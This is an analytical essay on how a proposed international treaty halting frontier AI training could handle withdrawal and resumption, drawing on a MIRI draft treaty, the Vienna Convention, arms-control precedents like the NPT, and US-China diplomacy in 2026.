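# Withdrawal Rights and Resumption Triggers in an Agreement to Halt Frontier AI

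## What an AI halt would forbid, and how states leave treaties

An AI halt is an agreement among states to stop training AI systems above a set limit, with monitoring of the chips used for training. Its advocates fear that developers will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to keep such systems under control. No halt exists, but anyone drafting one faces a familiar problem of arms control. A state will hesitate to give up a powerful technology if a rival might carry on with it, so the drafters have to specify when a member state may leave and when members may resume training above the limit.

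Drafters can handle withdrawal and resumption in three broad ways. The agreement can let each state judge for itself when to withdraw, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does. It can allow withdrawal but specify that leaving gives a state no right to build frontier AI. Or it can set out in advance the conditions under which members may resume development. How much the choice matters depends on what members would have given up, what they would still hold, and what rules general treaty law supplies for matters the agreement doesn't cover.

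### The limits in the MIRI draft

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published a draft treaty with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would hold back AI development until it can proceed safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study.

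The draft's central rule forbids any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total used in training measures the size of the run. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of a finished model, including every model that predates the agreement. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3×10^24 by the draft's own figures. Developers have released many of these models openly, and nobody can stop people from using those, but members could still prevent large modifications.

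Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these ceilings would be legal under supervision. The member must report the run before it starts, give access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would have no oversight. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they use computation as a proxy.

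A second set of rules covers hardware, measured in H100-equivalents (one is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, roughly $500,000 of equipment at 2025 prices, must be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Members have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, list and consolidate these clusters, and must update the list at least every 90 days.

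The limits on training compute and cluster size reinforce each other. The draft's commentary estimates that a 10^22 FLOP training run would take about a week on 16 H100s. At that rate, a 10^24 FLOP run would take about a hundred weeks on the same chips, so an unmonitored cluster of legal size would be a very slow way to cheat. Finishing the larger run in about a week would require 1,600 chips, which would cost about $50 million at the same prices.

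Limits on computation alone would become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three years of unchecked progress at that rate, a training run at the ceiling would do what once took 27 times as much computation. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This is probably its most intrusive provision, and Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

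Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a Director-General, tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. The Executive Council sets policy and approves challenge inspections. Its only initial members are the United States and China. The Council decides by consensus, and either country can veto the Technical Body's decisions. The Director-General can change the FLOP limits immediately if delay would pose a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

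The draft also lets members keep using existing AI systems and keep their chips under monitoring, which matters just as much for exit. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that decided to flout the agreement might move quickly, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if members had dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them. They accept this risk to preserve the benefits of current AI, and rely on verification and the will to enforce the agreement. A state leaving such a halt would therefore keep its data centers and trained models, though it would lack permission to resume development and would have missed some years of research.

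### Withdrawal, suspension, termination and resumption

Suppose a halt has forty members. If one withdraws, by giving notice and lawfully leaving, the agreement still binds the other thirty-nine. If a member stays in but secretly trains a model above the limit, the others may suspend some or all of their own duties for a time. The treaty still exists during a suspension, and the duties can resume. Termination ends the agreement for every member, including its inspections.

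Under resumption, members restart training while staying in the agreement. They may train up to whatever the text now permits, and the declarations, inspections and remaining limits still bind them. A state that withdraws normally sheds the inspectors along with the limits, so its rivals lose sight of what it is doing when they most want to know. An agreement that allows resumption might contain a resumption trigger, which is an event named in advance that permits members to restart specified development. The obvious candidate is verified training by a rival above some threshold. The agreement might instead contain a relaxation condition, usually progress in safety, on which the limits rise for all members together.

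The MIRI draft relies on relaxing its limits from within the agreement. The conditions it suggests for this include a field of alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a track record of several years, an established consensus that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. The agreement already provides a way to resume, since the Technical Body can propose different limits and authorize particular runs above 10^24 FLOP for purposes it considers safe. Washington and Beijing would both have to agree.

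If a rival trains anyway, the draft relies on diplomatic pressure, sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt the project. But it also anticipates that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of someone else's covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A resumption trigger is an attempt to settle that choice in advance.

### What the Vienna Convention supplies

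When a treaty has no rules on withdrawal, the default rules come from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has signed but not ratified the convention, though American officials have long accepted many of its provisions as customary law. The convention allows withdrawal less freely than one might expect (FCDO, 1980).

Under Article 54, a state may withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the members consent. Article 56 covers treaties with no exit clause. The presumption is that no member may leave unless it is established that the members meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the departing state must give at least twelve months' notice. Omitting the clause would not fully prevent withdrawal, since a state that wanted to leave would surely argue that an agreement touching its security implies a right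 to do so. The omission would guarantee a dispute over whether the departure was lawful.

Article 60 covers breach. A breach is "material" if a state repudiates the treaty without legal ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose, and a secret run above the ceiling would fit that description easily. (A late chip register might not.) In a treaty between two states, the injured one may then terminate or suspend. With more members the options narrow:

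- All the other members, acting unanimously, may suspend or terminate the treaty, either toward the violator alone or for everyone.
- A member that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any member except the violator may suspend the treaty with respect to itself, in whole or in part, if the treaty is of a kind where one material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

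The last of these seems to fit a halt especially well, because one state's forbidden training run would alter the position of every state that had refrained. Since the suspension can be partial, a member could in principle lift its own training limit and keep the inspections in place. That would come close to a resumption trigger, without the parties having had to negotiate one.

Suspension is still a weak substitute. While a treaty is suspended, Article 72 requires the parties to refrain from acts that tend to obstruct its return to operation. Training a far more capable model might well count as such an act, because the model cannot be untrained once copies exist. More seriously, Article 60 applies only when a member commits the breach. A state that never joined, or has lawfully left, has no obligations to breach, so the article gives members no release if the rival they fear is outside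 the agreement.

They would have to turn to Article 62, on fundamental changes of circumstances, which would probably not help them. The article bars states from invoking such a change unless the members did not foresee it, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A rival's breakout might meet the second and third conditions, but it can hardly count as unforeseen, because the possibility of a breakout is the reason for a halt. Scher and colleagues name countries outside the agreement and covert state projects inside it as two ways their own plan could fail. A member also cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused.

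The procedure is also slow. Under Article 65, a state that invokes one of the Convention's own grounds must tell the other members what it proposes and why, then wait at least three months except in cases of special urgency. If another member objects, the two must seek a peaceful settlement, and either can start formal conciliation only after twelve months without one. These periods are too long for responding to a run that 1,600 chips could finish in a week, so a timely exit would depend on how broadly "special urgency" is read.

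Under Article 70, a state that withdraws from a treaty no longer has to perform it once the withdrawal takes effect. Rights, obligations and legal situations that arose from carrying out the treaty before that date remain, so the state is still responsible for earlier violations. The state also remains bound during the notice period, the time between announcing a withdrawal and its taking effect, and under Article 68 it may revoke the notice in that time. The ban on training, however, is a continuing duty, so it ends when the withdrawal takes effect.

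These rules apply "unless the treaty otherwise provides". The FCDO text includes similar exceptions in several places, including the articles on exit, suspension and breach. Drafters can therefore write a trigger that covers non-members, shorten the waiting periods, or attach lasting duties to departure. The MIRI draft already goes some way toward the last option. Its opening article, which is separate from its article on withdrawal, denies non-members the AI chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence.

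A treaty can also remain legally in force after it has stopped working. Under Article 55 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a multilateral treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number needed to bring it into force. A halt on the MIRI model could therefore remain in force after the United States or China left, but supervised training runs require written approval from inspectors of both countries, and the Executive Council would have lost half its original members.

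### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No agreement between the United States and China so far limits AI training. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to create a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits and next meet by November, and the two governments would open a channel for AI incidents, according to the White House fact sheet of 25 September, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The governments did not make clear what sort of incident would warrant using the channel.

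Trump ruled out a slowdown the next day. He told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year and intended to keep the lead, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China has been less direct. Asked on 14 September about calls to slow frontier AI, a Foreign Ministry spokesman condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, took this as a sign that China would continue on its own course, and noted that the Chinese government treats AI as a tool of economic growth and global power. The spokesman rejected the American proposals and the motives behind them, but did not say that China would refuse a halt on equal terms.

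In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent set out the American aims for the Dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and he warned against "illusions" about their differences. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) pointed out that he did not say whether the incident channel was working. Six days after the speech, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected.

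Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI always under human control, according to the state news agency's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA did not find this in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Even if fully written out, the agreement would cover the use of AI systems but not their training.

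Trump's tone did shift. On 20 November he announced, without giving details, that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. He also said he was open to "reasonable" rules, though not ones that would destroy trillions of dollars of value. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reported that Bessent, in the same CNBC interview, said of the AI race that "we must stay ahead". At most, these steps resemble the confidence-building measures with which Scher and colleagues would begin a gradual approach to a halt.

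In the United States, Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, urged Congress in late November to "pause advanced AI development with urgency", VOA reported. The latest public signals from China are against a pause. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported around the start of December that Chinese AI experts had rejected the American companies' appeals and wanted innovation to continue alongside safety measures. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

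## The case for letting each state judge when to leave

Governments drafting a halt would probably start from Article X(1) of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement in which most of the world's states renounced nuclear weapons. Article X(1) is a self-judging supreme-interests clause, which means that a state may leave if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Several major arms control treaties have a similar clause, so officials would know what they were signing.

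### The elements of Article X(1)

The article gives each party a right to withdraw "in exercising its national sovereignty", without any other member's consent. Most importantly, the departing state "decides" whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy and need not prove that they are. The ABM Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet missile defenses, used the same formula. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer 2005), a study of how states leave their agreements, quotes the lawyer Abram Chayes, who wrote in 1972 that the ABM Treaty's formula left all such judgments to the withdrawing party alone.

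The article does limit what a state may decide about. The events must be extraordinary, relate to the subject matter of the treaty, and have jeopardized the country's supreme interests. A trade dispute would not qualify under the NPT on any natural reading. Under a halt, a rival's secret training run plainly would qualify, while a recession that a government blamed on the lack of new AI systems would be a harder case. Because the article says "have jeopardized," the events must already have put the state's interests in jeopardy. A government that feared a rival's next training run would presumably argue that the rival's purchase of the chips was the extraordinary event.

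The remaining requirements are procedural, so other states can check whether the departing state has met them. It must give three months' notice to all other parties and the United Nations Security Council, and the notice must state the events it regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests. Helfer notes that international law treats an exit that fails a treaty's conditions as ineffective, so a state that just stopped complying would still be a party and would be in breach.

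The substantive test is weak, but most treaties have none. Helfer reviewed the model clauses that the UN and other organizations publish for treaty drafters and found that the great majority let a state leave without giving a justification. A typical notice of withdrawal is a letter of two or three paragraphs. Arms control treaties are unusual in requiring a state to give reasons.

### Origins in the 1963 test ban

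The wording comes from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain gave up nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. American negotiators wanted an explicit withdrawal clause, largely because China was outside the treaty and working toward its first bomb. An Anglo-American draft of 1962 had listed specific grounds for leaving, including nuclear explosions by a state that was not a party. Soviet negotiators thought the clause unnecessary because they believed any sovereign state could leave a treaty anyway. The final text replaced the list with a general formula, and its reference to national sovereignty accommodated the Soviet position.

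The clause was therefore first written to deal with a rival outside the agreement, a problem a halt would also face. The 1963 treaty required a departing state only to give the other parties three months' notice. The NPT still left the decision to the departing state, but also required it to notify the Security Council and state its reasons, giving the Council three months to consider the matter before the exit took effect.

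Later treaties use the same formula with different procedures, though all five treaties below require a statement of the extraordinary events. The depositary, here the UN Secretary-General, is the official who keeps the treaty and receives formal notices about it.

| Treaty | Notice period | Who receives the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968), Article X | 3 months | All other parties; Security Council |
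| Biological Weapons Convention (1972), Article XIII | 3 months | All other parties; Security Council |
| ABM Treaty (1972), Article XV | 6 months | The other party |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993), Article XVI | 90 days | All other parties; the convention's Executive Council; the depositary; Security Council |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017), Article 17 | 12 months, extended if the state is then in an armed conflict | The depositary |

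The extension for armed conflict is the most demanding of these terms. A state at war when its twelve months run out must keep complying until it is no longer a party to the conflict, which keeps it in the treaty when it may most want to leave. No nuclear-armed state has accepted this condition.

### Why states might accept more if they can leave

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. A government negotiating a treaty can't know how burdensome compliance will be in ten years, and a right to leave limits the harm if the treaty turns out badly. An exit clause should therefore lead more states to ratify, and they may accept deeper commitments than they would if ratification were irrevocable. This matters for a halt on the MIRI model, which could last for decades and would restrict research as well as training. It's hard to imagine an American or Chinese government accepting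 those terms with no way out.

Once a treaty is in force, the same right creates problems because states may leave, or threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Members who expect this have less reason to commit to the agreement. Under a halt, a government that doubted its partners would probably keep its training teams together and its data centers ready, which would make its partners more nervous.

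John Setear, a legal scholar who studied the ozone treaties, concluded that negotiators should restrict exit as much as possible and ideally bar it. Helfer objects that this advice suits a treaty that already includes all the relevant states. While governments are still deciding whether to join, strict limits on leaving may keep them out. Helfer wants conditions that deter opportunists without driving away signatories, though he doubts that negotiators can set them precisely.

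A longer notice period is one such condition. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (Peacock et al., 2020) cites *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010) for the view that withdrawal provisions with relatively long notice are especially useful against free-riding, in which a state benefits from other members' restraint without contributing its own. Peacock et al. describe this benefit as one that earlier studies had theorized. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish that a supreme-interests clause has brought any particular state into an arms control treaty.

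States rarely withdraw from multilateral treaties. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one for every 21 ratifications. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5 percent. Even so, withdrawals were more frequent than lawyers had supposed, at about one every ten days since 1975. A later dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, found over 4,800 withdrawals in the UN's archive of treaties from 1919 to 2019, with peaks in periods of upheaval such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War.

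These figures are only mildly reassuring about a halt. Helfer counts a withdrawal from an obsolete labor convention the same as a withdrawal from the NPT. He omits treaties between two states, such as the ABM Treaty, as well as threats to withdraw and notices that states later revoked. He also points out that many treaties require so little of their members that nobody needs to leave. A halt would require a great deal, and withdrawals have peaked in periods of upheaval like the one advanced AI might cause.

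### Lawful exit and secret cheating

Advocates of an exit clause can also argue that a state determined to stop complying will do so whatever the treaty permits. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight of its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, though neither organization's founding treaty had an exit clause. Helfer notes that these states all came back within a few years and accepted the pretense that they had only stopped participating. A state that left a halt could return on similar terms, but it might bring back a model it had trained in the meantime.

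If a state is going to stop complying, the others should prefer that it do so openly. A lawful exit gives them a date and an explanation, and inspectors can keep working until that date, whereas a secret violation may not be discovered until the prohibited training is over. A government that can leave lawfully also has less need to lie, at least if it wants freedom to respond to a rival rather than a lead that depends on surprise.

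It is less certain that states choose exit over cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention has allowed withdrawal on three months' notice since it took effect in 1975. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviews comparable treaties and notes that no state has ever used this provision, and that Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation. The Soviet Union had secretly kept its weapons program going while remaining a party, which was easier than leaving because the convention had no inspectors.

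Helfer asks why any government would leave publicly if it could cheat with little risk of discovery. His most complete answer concerns agreements on shared standards, such as the language of air traffic control, where secret deviation is pointless and a public threat to leave can force a renegotiation. A halt differs because each state might gain by training in secret while the others held back. An exit clause can draw states away from cheating only if they expect inspectors to catch them, so it can supplement verification but is a poor substitute for it.

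A state that quit a halt would still benefit from everyone else's restraint, because fewer dangerous training runs make the world safer for members and non-members alike, whereas a state that quits a free-trade agreement loses its partners' lower tariffs. Members of a halt can therefore make a state worse off for leaving only by withholding something they control. The MIRI draft would do this by denying AI chips to non-members, though this would be least effective against a country that makes its own.

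### Finke's four months

In a paper he presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2026, Lennart Finke applies this reasoning to AI. He assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to a limit on training compute similar to MIRI's, and that some non-members have much less capacity to build frontier AI, but enough to matter. He also assumes that members have no technical way to shut down one another's data centers, so a member's main reason to comply is to protect its reputation.

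Under those conditions, Finke would let a member leave because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice. He thinks such a clause preserves sovereignty well but is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe to develop, and that other states can't easily verify that the condition has been met. He would include it because of the capable non-member, and would leave it out if no such state existed.

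Finke derives the notice period from a scenario. A non-member that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit, which would put it roughly level with the leading members, and begins to build the facilities to house them. Finke wants the members to have at least enough time to stay ahead. He takes the limit to be about what a single American data center contributes to a current frontier training run, and looks at how quickly companies build such data centers. The fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data center takes 12 months, according to figures he cites from the research group Epoch AI, while the fastest completed buildout of a frontier facility took about four months. He adopts the shorter time as the notice period. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would then be free to train at about the time the rival could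 start.

That leaves no time for delay. If intelligence agencies took six weeks to notice the building site and the cabinet debated for another two, the rival could begin training two months before the member was free to respond. The member would at least have its own data centers ready, so it would not need time to build them.

The figure also depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Finke warns that construction could be faster at the smallest scale the agreement restricts. Under the MIRI draft, 1,600 H100 chips could reach the training ceiling in about a week. They need only a few megawatts of power, and a rival could fit them into an existing building. Applied to that ceiling, Finke's method would yield a notice period much shorter than four months, perhaps too short to be worth having.

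Four months is already fairly brief. It falls at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed, which means that most of those agreements require longer. Among the arms control treaties it sits between the NPT's three months and the ABM Treaty's six. (Finke's appendix gives the NPT's period as six months, which is a mistake, but his derivation doesn't rely on it.)

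A harder problem is that a member facing an outside rival wants to leave quickly, whereas the members who stay want as much warning as possible, especially if the departing state is the United States or China. Finke's scenario addresses only the departing member's need to respond to a rival. If a leading member instead left to gain an advantage, the others would be free to train on the same day as that member only if they gave notice on the same day, so one notice could prompt many. Since a state can normally revoke its notice, it would lose little by giving notice as a precaution, and doing so might allow the members to bargain their way back. It might also lead every member to leave within a few months.

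Finke's willingness to drop the clause fits the law on breach fairly well. If every capable state is a member and one of them conducts a forbidden training run, the others can respond by suspending their own obligations. They lack that remedy against a non-member. Finke suggests that a non-member's sudden progress might count as a fundamental change of circumstances under the Vienna Convention, but that argument would probably fail because the convention excludes changes the parties foresaw.

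His historical support for omitting the clause is weaker. He cites the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of navies, and the controversy over later withdrawals from the NPT and the ABM Treaty. But by Finke's own account, after about 14 years any party could end the naval treaty on two years' notice without giving a reason. The example therefore supports only the more modest proposal of a fixed period in which nobody may leave. Such a period also suits Finke's plan, since his agreement would initially last only five years. A government might accept being locked in for five years but not for several decades.

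### Whether a self-judging clause binds anyone

One objection is that a state promises very little if it may leave whenever it decides it must. If the United States or China could cite almost any event and start training three or four months later, the halt would last only as long as both wanted it to. Defenders of the clause can accept much of this and still point to what a state would lose by using it.

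A notice period gives the other members time to offer concessions, prepare sanctions or make plans of their own. North Korea gave notice under the NPT in 1993 and reversed course before its withdrawal took effect. Notice to the Security Council also brings in a body whose powers don't depend on the treaty. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in 2003 that a state could walk out of its treaty obligations without getting "off the hook of the Security Council". The Council's involvement would help least against the two most important members of a halt, the United States and China, because each can veto its decisions.

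When a government gives reasons for leaving an agreement, other states can challenge them. In March 2005 the United States left a protocol that let the International Court of Justice hear disputes about foreigners' access to their consulates. Helfer recounts that a State Department official defended the decision at some length. The official said that the court's interpretation had been unexpected, that the United States would comply with the judgments already made against it, and that 70 percent of the countries in the main convention had never joined the protocol. Even a very powerful state evidently thought its explanation mattered. Under a halt, a government that cited a rival's training run as its reason for leaving would face demands for the evidence, and a weak answer would hurt its standing with the states it hoped to keep as partners.

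How much an exit harms a state's reputation depends on the circumstances. Helfer expects an occasional exit to do little harm, particularly when a state is responding to events that nobody anticipated. Repeated exits look more like a record of broken promises, and so does an exit after taking a treaty's benefits, as when a state uses its NPT membership to build up civilian nuclear technology and then withdraws to make weapons. A state that stockpiled chips during a halt and then left would invite the same judgment.

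Penalties from outside a treaty are less dependable. American law authorizes trade sanctions and fishing restrictions against countries that defy the international whaling rules, including countries that have left the whaling convention. Helfer cites studies that found the United States had never imposed them for that reason, because they would have hurt American interests and relations with countries such as Japan and Russia. Punishing a major AI power would do far more harm to the country imposing the penalties.

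Reputation may also matter less to a state that expects to win the race. Finke observes that it is especially valuable if states with and without advanced AI will keep gaining from trade with each other, which he regards as uncertain. A government that believed a few months of unrestricted training would give it a lasting advantage might accept some loss of goodwill. A clause modeled on Article X would not prevent it from starting that training once its notice period had ended.

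## The case for barring a departing state from resuming development

Under a clause modeled on the NPT, a state that leaves a halt may start training as soon as its notice period ends. The MIRI draft keeps the right to withdraw but tries to prevent this by requiring the departing state to give up the means of building frontier AI before it leaves. It also warns that other states may use force if that state resumes development.

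Scher and colleagues would bar a departing state from resuming development because they believe superintelligence could cause human extinction no matter who builds it, so a government that resumes takes a risk on behalf of everyone else. They also fear that if one country left to race toward superintelligence, others might follow, so a single lawful exit could start the race that the members had agreed to avoid.

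### Leaving under Article XV

Article XV of the draft gives the agreement unlimited duration, so members can't wait for it to expire. It also repeats the NPT's supreme-interests clause almost word for word, so each member decides for itself whether its reasons justify leaving, just as under the NPT.

The departing state must give the Coalition Technical Body twelve months' notice. Unlike the NPT, the article doesn't require the state to notify the Security Council or to explain which events led to its decision. This omission is odd because a public statement of reasons is one of the few checks that a self-judging clause provides.

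The draft's main safeguards apply during the twelve months. In that time, the state must help the Technical Body and the members of the Executive Council certify that, once it has left, it will be unable to "develop, train, post-train, or deploy dangerous AI systems". (Post-training is further training of a finished model.) Dangerous systems include any above the agreement's thresholds. The state must also take its advanced chipmaking equipment and every chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and either send them abroad, to a place under Council-approved control, or make them permanently inoperable.

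Members keep their data centers during the halt, but a state that gave notice of withdrawal would have to surrender its own within the year. It might also lose its current AI services, because dozens of existing models exceed the draft's training ceiling and, on a plain reading, the departing state must give up the ability to run them. For a country whose businesses depended on such models, leaving could do more harm than the training ban had.

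The article's last paragraph leaves a former member subject to protective actions, the coercive measures in Article XII. An earlier paragraph has departing states acknowledge that their cooperation helps everyone avoid those measures, which implicitly threatens force.

Scher and colleagues concede that the duties to certify and disarm go beyond any withdrawal provisions they could readily find, but they have precedents for separate parts of the article. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice of withdrawal, and the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. The North Korean precedent is weaker than it looks because the Council acted under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea as a UN member, and didn't need to rely on any lasting duty under the NPT.

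The larger problem is that Article XV works only if the departing state cooperates in its own disarmament. A government could give notice in January and expel the inspectors in March. That would breach the agreement, but the government would still have its chips and could start training at once.

### Force against a state that resumes

Article XII sets out what members may do in that case. If credible evidence indicates that any state or other actor is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or imminently intends to, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips, or destroy them by military action. The response must be necessary and proportionate. Outside emergencies, members should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

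The article also includes terms meant to limit abuse. The acting state must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the operation to annex territory or bring about regime change. Other members agree not to retaliate or treat the operation as aggression.

No one has to approve a protective action in advance. The Executive Council reviews it afterward and can respond if it finds the action unnecessary or disproportionate. Since the Council decides by consensus, it could presumably censure the United States or China only with that country's agreement.

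Article XV requires that a departing state lose the ability to train any system above the thresholds, but Article XII permits force only against activities aimed at superintelligence. A former member that trained a commercial model slightly above the thresholds could deny that it was pursuing superintelligence. Other states would then have to decide whether to bomb a data center while its purpose was in dispute.

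Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements often leave the threat of force implicit. They prefer to state it because deterrence is central to their plan, and because an explicit rule can limit when and how force is used. Their examples include Stuxnet, the cyberweapon that destroyed many Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it failed to cooperate with weapons inspectors. In each case, much stronger states acted against a country without nuclear weapons. The examples therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone would attack data centers in the United States or China, whose departure would most damage a halt.

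### Killswitches and chips in third countries

The notes to Article XV describe stronger barriers that the draft leaves out. American and Chinese officials could install killswitches in each other's clusters, so that either country could permanently shut off the other's chips. Manufacturers could build all new AI chips with locks that require continuing approval from several members, who would withhold it from a country that left. Members could also move key AI infrastructure into third countries, where others could confiscate or destroy it after a withdrawal.

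These measures have a great advantage over Article XV because they would work without the departing government's cooperation. But they would also create new dangers. A killswitch would let one country cripple the other's AI services during a crisis over trade or Taiwan, and hackers would have a strong incentive to find it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass remote monitoring, and a remote shutdown would probably have the same weakness. Licensing seems less dangerous because members could restore an approval they had withheld, but it would not affect chips made before the locks were introduced.

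Placing chips abroad requires no new technology, but the host country would gain considerable power over the countries whose chips it held, and it would need to be able to resist pressure from them. A small country that held much of America's computing capacity might struggle to refuse an American demand to return it.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a pause that relies on the design of the chips instead. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained this "hardwired pause" in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. They also described it with the economist Barry Eichengreen in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English, and argued that it could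 last a decade or more.

The chips in today's large data centers can both train models and run finished ones (inference). Under a hardwired pause, factories would stop making training-capable chips and produce inference-only chips, whose design restricts the operations that training needs. Some of the new chips would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. Members would register the existing training-capable chips, check that nobody was training on them, and retire them as the replacements arrived. Eichengreen and colleagues want to retire the old chips so that nobody can use them in a renewed race.

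A state that left after the phase-out would have data centers full of chips that were nearly useless for training a frontier model. It would first have to make or buy different chips, which would give other countries time to respond without confiscating anything. Destroying existing chips would also gain time, but it would sacrifice current AI services, many of which a hardwired pause would preserve.

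The length of the delay it would create is less certain. MIRI estimated that rebuilding would take a decade or more, but it assumed that members had dismantled the chip industry as well as the chips. Under a hardwired pause the factories would keep running, so a country that controlled advanced ones could presumably return to training-capable designs much sooner.

Few countries could make advanced AI chips alone. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Fithian told Nautilus that China had probably come closest to a complete domestic supply chain but still needed foreign components.

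The pause would be weakest in its first years, when chips capable of AI training would still be common. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, concludes that tracking new chip production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that countries might not sustain a pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips.

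Fithian is reassured by the size of frontier training runs. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, which would be very hard to hide. But better algorithms would make such runs easier to hide. If they cut the required computation by a factor of three each year, the rate in the MIRI commentary, the same run would need only about 400 chips after five years. Algorithmic progress would probably slow once frontier training stopped, but Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge that the length of a workable pause depends on it.

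A forum post, *AI Breakout Time*, also bases an enforceable pause on the time a state would need to break out of it. It cites the 2015 Iran nuclear deal as a precedent and attributes the deal's collapse largely to political pressures unrelated to its use of breakout time. That may be right, but the United States left the deal in 2018 even though the limits applied to Iran. Slowing resumption does not by itself persuade governments to stay in an agreement.

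### Ending a halt only on evidence of safety

If withdrawal gives no right to build, members can lawfully return to frontier development only by raising the limits together. Many supporters of a halt think only evidence of safety should justify raising them. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely.

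On this view, a rival's progress is a poor reason to resume, because if one unsafe project threatens everyone, a second adds to the danger. Scher and colleagues would instead wait for the controls and the progress in alignment research that their draft lists as conditions. They say leaders might also require solutions to unemployment, concentrated power and geopolitical instability, though each added condition would make the halt harder to end.

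Scher and colleagues plan for a halt lasting decades because nobody knows how difficult alignment will be. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI systems do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues respond that early systems may be unable to solve the problem quickly, that more capable systems would be more dangerous to create, and that developers may not be able to trust or control either kind.

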